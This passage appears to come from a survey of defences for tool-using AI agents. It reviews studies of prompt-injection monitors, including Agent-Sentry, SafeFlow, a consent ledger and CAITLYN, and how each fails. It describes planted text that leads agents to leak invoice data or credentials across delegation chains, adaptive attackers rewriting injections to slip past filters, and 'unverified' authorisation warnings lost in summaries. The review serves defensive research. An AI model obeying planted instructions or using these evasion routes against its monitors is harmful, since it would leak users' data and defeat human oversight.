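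ToolFence lets a model extend its rules so that people don't have to write them all in advance, but an attacker can then try to persuade that model. This weakness matters more when an attack is gradual. AgentLAB spreads its planted text over many records, each of which makes the next step look like a normal part of the job. Its attacks succeeded against ToolFence 29.4% of the time with Qwen3-max and 38.3% with Llama 3.3-70B, compared with 76.3% and 82.1% without a defence. Li, Cao and Xiao explain that the harmful action can come to look like a necessary step, and the reviewer may then grant a permission that is too broad.

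## Tests of monitors that judge intent

A monitor that only enforces permissions can't stop an attack made up entirely of permitted calls. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". A planted instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send it to the auditor. The agent may send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Only the history of the file shows that sending it would break the user's condition.

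To catch this, a monitor has to work out what a call is for or what it would do. This is the purpose check from the formal models, and it needs judgement as well as comparisons of sets and ranks. Some designers leave the judgement to a language model or a person, while others use models to gather the evidence and fixed rules to decide.

### Agent-Sentry: comparison with past runs

Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-SENTRY*, start from the assumption that an agent built for one job, such as banking, mostly repeats a limited set of patterns. Their monitor learns these patterns from recorded runs, so nobody has to write a policy. It works as follows:

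1. It separates tools that retrieve information from tools that act, for example by sending or deleting an e-mail, and checks only the actions.
2. For each action in a recorded run, it notes which retrieval calls came earlier and whether the arguments came from the user's request or from retrieved text. It finds the source of an argument by matching strings.
3. It sorts these patterns into three graphs, for patterns found only in honest runs, only in attacks, or in both.
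4. When a live agent proposes an action, the monitor allows it if the pattern is known only from honest runs and blocks it if the pattern is known only from attacks.
5. It refers every other action, including any with a new pattern, to a language model, which judges whether the action fits the user's request.

The judge sees the request, the earlier calls and the proposed call, but no retrieved text, so planted text can't reach it directly. The agent could still copy planted text from a document into the arguments of the proposed call, where the judge would read it.

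In the invoice case, a handoff to the mail agent would probably match an attack pattern or no pattern at all. A judge that had read only "Pay this invoice from our supplier and file it" would have good reason to refuse the handoff. A payment to a false account number, however, would fit the request and follow the same pattern as a legitimate payment.

#### Results on seen and unseen runs

The main test used 6,733 recorded runs based on AgentDojo, of which 1,455 were benign and 5,278 contained attacks. Averaged over four kinds of agent, the monitor allowed 94.6% of benign runs and missed 9.5% of attacks, but all of these runs had also been used to build the monitor's graphs.

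With graphs built from half of the runs, the monitor allowed 79.6% of honest runs and missed 7.5% of attacks. This test included the half used to build the graphs. If the monitor allowed 94.6% of the honest runs in that half, it allowed only about 65% of the honest runs it had not seen. The same calculation gives about 70% for graphs built from 90% of the runs. An operator whose agent often takes on new kinds of work should therefore expect far more interruptions than the headline figure suggests.

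Learning from more runs also made the monitor miss slightly more attacks. Some patterns it had previously seen only in attacks also appeared in the additional honest runs, so it referred them to the judge instead of blocking them.

Even with complete graphs, 61.6% of banking runs and 70.1% of Slack runs followed patterns found in both honest runs and attacks, so the judge had to decide them. The judge made all the remaining errors. Attacks got through most often in these two areas, at 13.2% in banking and 18.6% in Slack, compared with 2.3% in travel and 3.8% in office work.

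Sequeira and colleagues report that, in replays of GPT-4o's recorded AgentDojo runs, Agent-Sentry stopped over 96% of attacks while preserving up to 98% of the agent's usefulness.

### SafeFlow: a path across several agents

An attack can also be split among several agents so that no single step looks wrong. One agent reads a credential, another rewrites it and a third sends it out. Dai, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SafeFlow*, describe a monitor that reconstructs the whole path before the last step takes effect:

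1. A language model labels the risks in the request, using a fixed list. The default list has seven labels: two for protected sources (sensitive data and credentials), four for risky sinks (such as sending data outside or running code), and one for text that tries to override the agents' instructions.
2. A model divides the request into subtasks. Ordinary code then copies the labels along every handoff, message and retrieval.
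3. At each step, a model reconstructs the context from messages, retrieved text and tool results. Low-risk or reversible actions can run immediately, but SafeFlow holds irreversible ones.
4. Fixed rules search the whole workflow for forbidden paths, such as one from a credential to an outside recipient. A held action goes ahead only if the task needs it and its target is authorised.
5. SafeFlow records the path that led to the decision.

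The models can supply evidence but can't remove a label, so data keeps its warning label even if an attacker persuades a model that a transfer is harmless. The models can still fail to attach a label, and the rules then have no label to act on.

In the invoice case, the mail agent's search would attach a "sensitive data" label to the correspondence, and SafeFlow would hold the forwarding message and block it. The default list of labels has no separate one for payments, but Dai and colleagues also tested a longer list of 14 that includes one for financial transfers.

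They tested SafeFlow on four benchmarks, with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the monitor's model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attack success without a defence | Attack success with SafeFlow | False positives with SafeFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB | Prompt injection | 71.8% | 11.8% | 4.6% |
| AgentHarm | Unsafe use of tools | 62.7% | 12.7% | 6.1% |
| RedCode | Risky code | 68.2% | 9.1% | 7.2% |
| SafeArena | Harmful web tasks | 74.6% | 17.3% | 5.6% |

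The average attack success rate fell from 69.3% to 12.7%, but only ASB tests prompt injection, so its row is the most relevant to injected delegation. On ASB, completion of honest tasks fell from 96.5% to 92.4%. Dai and colleagues also paired each harmful task with an honest counterpart and counted a success only if the system blocked the harmful task and completed the honest one. A monitor can't do well on this measure by blocking everything or allowing everything. SafeFlow succeeded on 81.5% of ASB pairs, compared with 27.2% without a defence.

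SafeFlow added an average of 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful workflow. DelegateGuard adds only microseconds, but SafeFlow's delay may be acceptable for a task that already involves several agents.

#### Intent along a delegation chain

Dai and colleagues separated attacks visible within one agent's view from attacks that became clear only when the monitor combined several agents' steps. On ASB, the first group succeeded 10.0% of the time and the second 13.6%. The gap was similarly small on the other benchmarks, so SafeFlow kept most of its protection when an attack crossed a handoff between agents.

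In two further experiments, this protection weakened when less information was available. When only three of the seven labels could cross handoffs, messages and rewrites, average attack success rose from 12.7% to 22.8%. With only local evidence, the model that reconstructs context recovered the dangerous path in 63.5% of harmful workflows, and attack success was 25.4%. With everything upstream, it recovered the path in 89.2%, and attack success was 12.4%. A monitor that checks only whether each agent's own subtask looks reasonable would therefore miss many of these attacks.

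DelegateGuard relies on the purpose that each agent declares, whereas SafeFlow infers risk from what the agents read and do, which is harder for a compromised agent to falsify. However, SafeFlow needs a complete record of the handoffs. If one is missing, the events on either side of it appear unconnected, much as in the logs that Mishra and Sharad studied. The tested workflows had only 3 to 10 steps, and a longer chain would have more handoffs that could be missing from the record.

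### The Cumulative Consent Ledger: what an action would complete

Hossain and colleagues designed their monitor, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, for cases like the auditor's file. It predicts the combined effect of a proposed action and the steps that led to it, and compares that effect with the user's original conditions. It makes no additional calls to a language model.

A trusted recorder first logs what the agent's tools actually did, ignoring the agent's own account. The monitor then tracks the ancestry of each file, which accumulates like the secrecy labels in the formal models, so a file inherits the ancestry of every input, even one from which the agent copied nothing. Before an important action $a$, the monitor uses the recorded state $S$ and the user's policy $P$ to reach one of three verdicts:

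$$V(P,S,a) = \begin{cases} \text{unknown} & \text{if the record behind } a \text{ is incomplete} \\ \text{violation} & \text{if the predicted effect breaks } P \\ \text{allowed} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the auditor example, the record shows that the file came from raw invoice rows, so the monitor predicts that sending it would give the auditor those rows, which breaks the "summary totals only" condition. The researchers tested a strict setting, in which the monitor blocks "unknown" actions as well as violations.

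As with Alice's flight budget, the monitor can apply a condition only if someone has stated it clearly in the policy.

#### Detection and blocking

Hossain and colleagues ran their main test on 24 attack scenarios and 24 matching honest ones, none of which they had used in development. In 16 of the attack scenarios, the violation could be recognized only by looking at earlier steps. They scripted five variants of each scenario, giving 120 points at which an agent was about to break the policy and 120 honest equivalents.

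The monitor caught 69 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps (86%) and 38 of the 40 that were visible in the call itself (95%). It raised 5 false alerts in the 120 honest cases and returned "unknown" in 2 more. These rates are per checkpoint, not per run. The five variants of each scenario are closely related, so the 120 attacks provide weaker evidence than 120 independent ones would.

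They also ran two agents with and without blocking.

| Agent's model | Blocking | Unsafe actions carried out | Honest runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Off | 52 of 120 | 104 of 120 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | On | 6 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 58 of 120 | 110 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 7 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

Blocking prevented almost nine in ten unsafe actions, but each agent also lost four honest runs. Both models have about 8 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. The monitor's rules would work the same way with a larger model, but a more capable agent might recover better from a block or take more complicated routes to the same result.

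Removing parts of the monitor showed how much it relied on history. It caught 48 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps when it lacked the links between files, and 16 when it had no accumulated record. When the researchers removed the user's policy and left only general warnings about sensitive actions, it caught 30, and false alerts rose from 5 to 15. When they withheld part of the event record, it caught 51, and honest completion fell to 76.7% because the monitor blocked every "unknown" case. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending such cases to a person and stating clearly what is missing.

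#### People as judges

In the same study, 80 volunteers each reviewed 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe, using one of four approval screens. Those who saw an ordinary prompt with only a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Those who saw the user's original conditions and a full log of events approved 32.5%. The ledger's screen presented the same facts as the log but connected them in one statement, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Volunteers who used it approved 24.2%.

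Most of the improvement came from providing the evidence in any form. After statistical adjustment, the ledger's advantage over the log was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point advantage to a 3.8-point disadvantage. The ledger gave no advantage on violations that depended on several linked steps, where volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, after a median of 33 seconds per decision. They would probably do worse at work, where attacks are rare and approval becomes a habit. Asking the user is therefore a weak last defence when the system could have blocked the action itself.

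### Model judges on easier and harder attacks

The same model judge can score very well on one benchmark and only moderately on another. *CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares its own filter with several others, including a language model that decides in one call whether a piece of text contains an attack. This judge evaluates text before the agent reads it, whereas Agent-Sentry's judge evaluates the agent's proposed actions. The table gives the share of attacks that each detector caught.

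| Attack set | Model judge | Model judge given examples | Small trained classifier | CAITLYN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 100% | 100% | 96.0% | 100% |
| ASPI | 76.3% | 69.9% | 29.0% | 76.3% |
| AgentDefense | 63.2% | 58.0% | 45.2% | 76.4% |
| SafeClawBench | 50.0% | 40.0% | 14.6% | 63.7% |

The judges and the classifier raised no false alarms on the honest texts, but CAITLYN flagged 2.8% of them. Giving the judge four examples made it worse on all three harder sets, perhaps because it then looked for attacks that resembled the examples.

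The model judge has perfect recall on AgentDojo and the small classifier does nearly as well, but the other test sets separate them clearly. Perfect recall on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence of how a judge will handle a different kind of attack, and AgentDojo is the main test for many of the monitors covered so far.

The lower scores also need careful interpretation, because the benchmarks put attacks in different places. AgentDojo puts them in tool results, as in the invoice case. ASPI puts them in the user's answer to a clarifying question, and SafeClawBench puts them in the user's own prompt. A judge on SafeClawBench has to decide whether the user's request is an attack, so the 50.0% does not show how often it would miss a paragraph planted in an invoice.

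#### Attacks without an obvious instruction

Liang and colleagues also built *Emerging*, a set of 200 attacks that are more like the invoice with a false account number. The attacks arrive in files, search results and web pages, and look like ordinary information. In one, a file lists a genuine security contact and then gives the attacker's address in a later status field.

The model judge made essentially no difference. The attacks succeeded in 76.0% to 78.0% of cases without a defence, depending on the agent, and in 76.0% to 79.0% with the judge. These overall rates understate the problem, because 40 of the 200 attacks never worked on any agent, with or without a defence. About 95% of the other 160 succeeded against undefended agents. The researchers designed the set to differ from known attacks, so the results show that the judge fails to stop such attacks, but not how common they are.

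CAITLYN has a language model write new detection rules from the attacks that got through. Software tests each proposed rule on attacks and honest text before adopting it. Four new rules cut attack success to about 39%. Nearly all the improvement came from three of the nine types of attack, whose success rates fell to between 0% and 4%, while four other types still succeeded 83% to 100% of the time. A rule learned from one attack did not necessarily protect against another with the same purpose.

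### When the word "unverified" disappears

Judges also depend on information from other parts of the system. An agent may report that an action is authorised when nobody has checked. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) tests what happens when a handoff keeps that claim but omits the warning that it is unverified.

Hu wrote 40 risky requests, such as giving a contractor access to a dashboard, that a monitor should approve only with verified authorisation. Each request came with a note. In one version, the note said that a planning agent had claimed the action was authorised, and marked the claim "(UNVERIFIED)". In the second version, the note said only that the action was authorised. Switching to the second version raised approval from 5% to 60% with Llama-3.1-8B, from 9% to 98% with Qwen2.5-14B, and from 6% to 98.5% with the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Some other models approved most of the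 requests even when the claim was marked unverified.

The warning can disappear without an attacker. Among 60 summaries written by five models, 10% to 13% omitted it completely. Models that compressed notes for long-term memory dropped it more often, in 36% to 90% of cases. In a full pipeline, one model summarised the claim, another compressed it for memory, and a third acted as the monitor. Across three monitors, approval of risky requests rose from 0–5% with the warning intact to 57–81% after summarising and compression.

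The monitors were also unreliable while the warning was still present, refusing 47% to 100% of safe requests. After the pipeline removed the warning, they refused none of them. The warning seems to have made the monitors more cautious about everything without helping them tell safe requests from risky ones. All three monitors ran on small, older open models, so stronger models may do better.

A more faithful summariser helped only partly. It retained the warning in 98% of cases, but the two monitors tested with it still approved 43% to 48% of risky requests. The summaries often gave the authorisation first and moved the warning to the end, where it was no longer clearly attached to the claim. Naming the claim's source was also less effective than marking the claim as unverified. In one test with Qwen2.5-14B, the approval rate was 87% when the note described the claim as "requester-reported"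 and 16% when it was marked "UNVERIFIED". This suggests that labelling a subagent's task with its origin might not be enough to stop the escalation attacks described by He and colleagues, unless the label also makes clear that the origin carries no authority.

Instructing the monitor to accept only verified authorisation solved the problem for Qwen2.5-14B, but with the same instruction Llama-3.1-8B approved only 2% of safe requests whose authorisation had been verified.

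#### Authorisation status as structured data

Hu proposes storing the status separately from the prose, in a field attached to the specific claim, which the monitor reads directly. In the invoice case, the record might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Action | Forward payment correspondence |
| Claimed authority | Required to complete processing |
| Source | Text of the invoice |
| Status | Unverified |

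Agents could summarise the invoice freely, but only trusted software could change the status to "verified", for example after the user approved that exact action. A monitor could then apply a simple rule, such as blocking any outside transmission whose status is not "verified", without interpreting the summary.

The harness also needs to carry the field from one agent to the next itself, as it would a delegation identifier, because models can lose it. Hu passed a status in JSON, a common data format, through two summarisers. Qwen2.5-7B preserved it in 85% to 88% of cases, depending on who scored the output, but Llama-3.1-8B preserved it in only 10%. The proposal follows from these failures, but it remains untested because Hu did not build such a system.

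### Adaptive attackers

Defences that do well against a fixed set of attacks usually do worse once attackers adapt to them. Three of these studies tested for this drop in performance, and all found it.

| Monitor | Original attacks | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| SafeFlow | 12.7% succeeded | 20.9% to 24.5% succeeded |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | Caught 69 of 80 violations; 6 of 120 runs unsafe | Caught 60 of 80 violations; 12 of 120 runs unsafe |
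| CAITLYN with its four new rules | Blocked a set of 113 attacks | 38 of the 113 escaped after rewriting |

Dai and colleagues changed the attacks to hide the evidence SafeFlow relies on, for instance by disguising the tool or the target, or by spreading the work over more agents. They also planted text aimed at the monitor's own model. False claims of authorisation were the most effective, but raised attack success only from 12.7% to 15.4%. SafeFlow's fixed rules may have helped, because the model could not clear a label.

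Hossain and colleagues fixed their attack strategy in advance, and they note that their result doesn't establish robustness against an attacker who keeps adjusting. Liang and colleagues came closer to testing that. Their attacker, a language model, could read the four new rules and try up to five rewrites, learning after each whether the filter had blocked it. It was not allowed to change an attack's target, and in 50 of the 113 attacks the target itself matched a rule. Of the 63 attacks it could rewrite, 38 (60%) escaped. Another round of rule-writing caught all 38 but raised false alarms on honest text from 0.4% to 2.0%. The attacker did not get a chance to adapt to the updated rules.

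Agent-Sentry's main results come from a fixed set of runs. Some attacks in that set follow the same patterns as legitimate work, but an attacker who knew the graphs could choose such patterns deliberately and leave the decision to the model judge. Hu's experiments have no active attacker, since ordinary summarising was enough to cause the failure.

### Judgement or fixed rules

Sequeira and colleagues found that most runs in banking and Slack followed patterns that occur in both honest work and attacks, so no rule based only on those patterns could separate the two. This is the best argument for judging intent, because the user's request supplies information that the patterns lack. A judge can also consider a task that nobody anticipated, whereas a fixed policy has to allow or refuse it by default.

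Fixed rules can also use the user's intent if someone has stated it clearly. The ledger enforced conditions such as "summary totals only" without a model judge, and it performed much worse when Hossain and colleagues removed those conditions. Rules also give the same result every time, whereas a model judge's answer can change when a warning moves within a sentence or a few examples are added. An operator can also find out why a rule blocked a payment. But rules cover only the cases they are written to cover, and CAITLYN's new rules had almost no effect on several types of attack.

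An attacker who fools the judge gains new authority if the judge can approve calls that the fixed rules don't cover. ToolFence's reviewing model can do this, as can Agent-Sentry's judge when a pattern is new. If the judge can only refuse calls, an attacker who fools it can still do only what the rules allow, although the judge's mistakes will stop some legitimate work.

Fixed rules can reasonably control payments, outside messages and new permissions, while a judge stops actions that the rules permit but that don't fit the request. In the invoice example, the rules would prevent the mail agent from sending anything outside, and the judge could flag the use of a mail agent as unnecessary for paying a bill.
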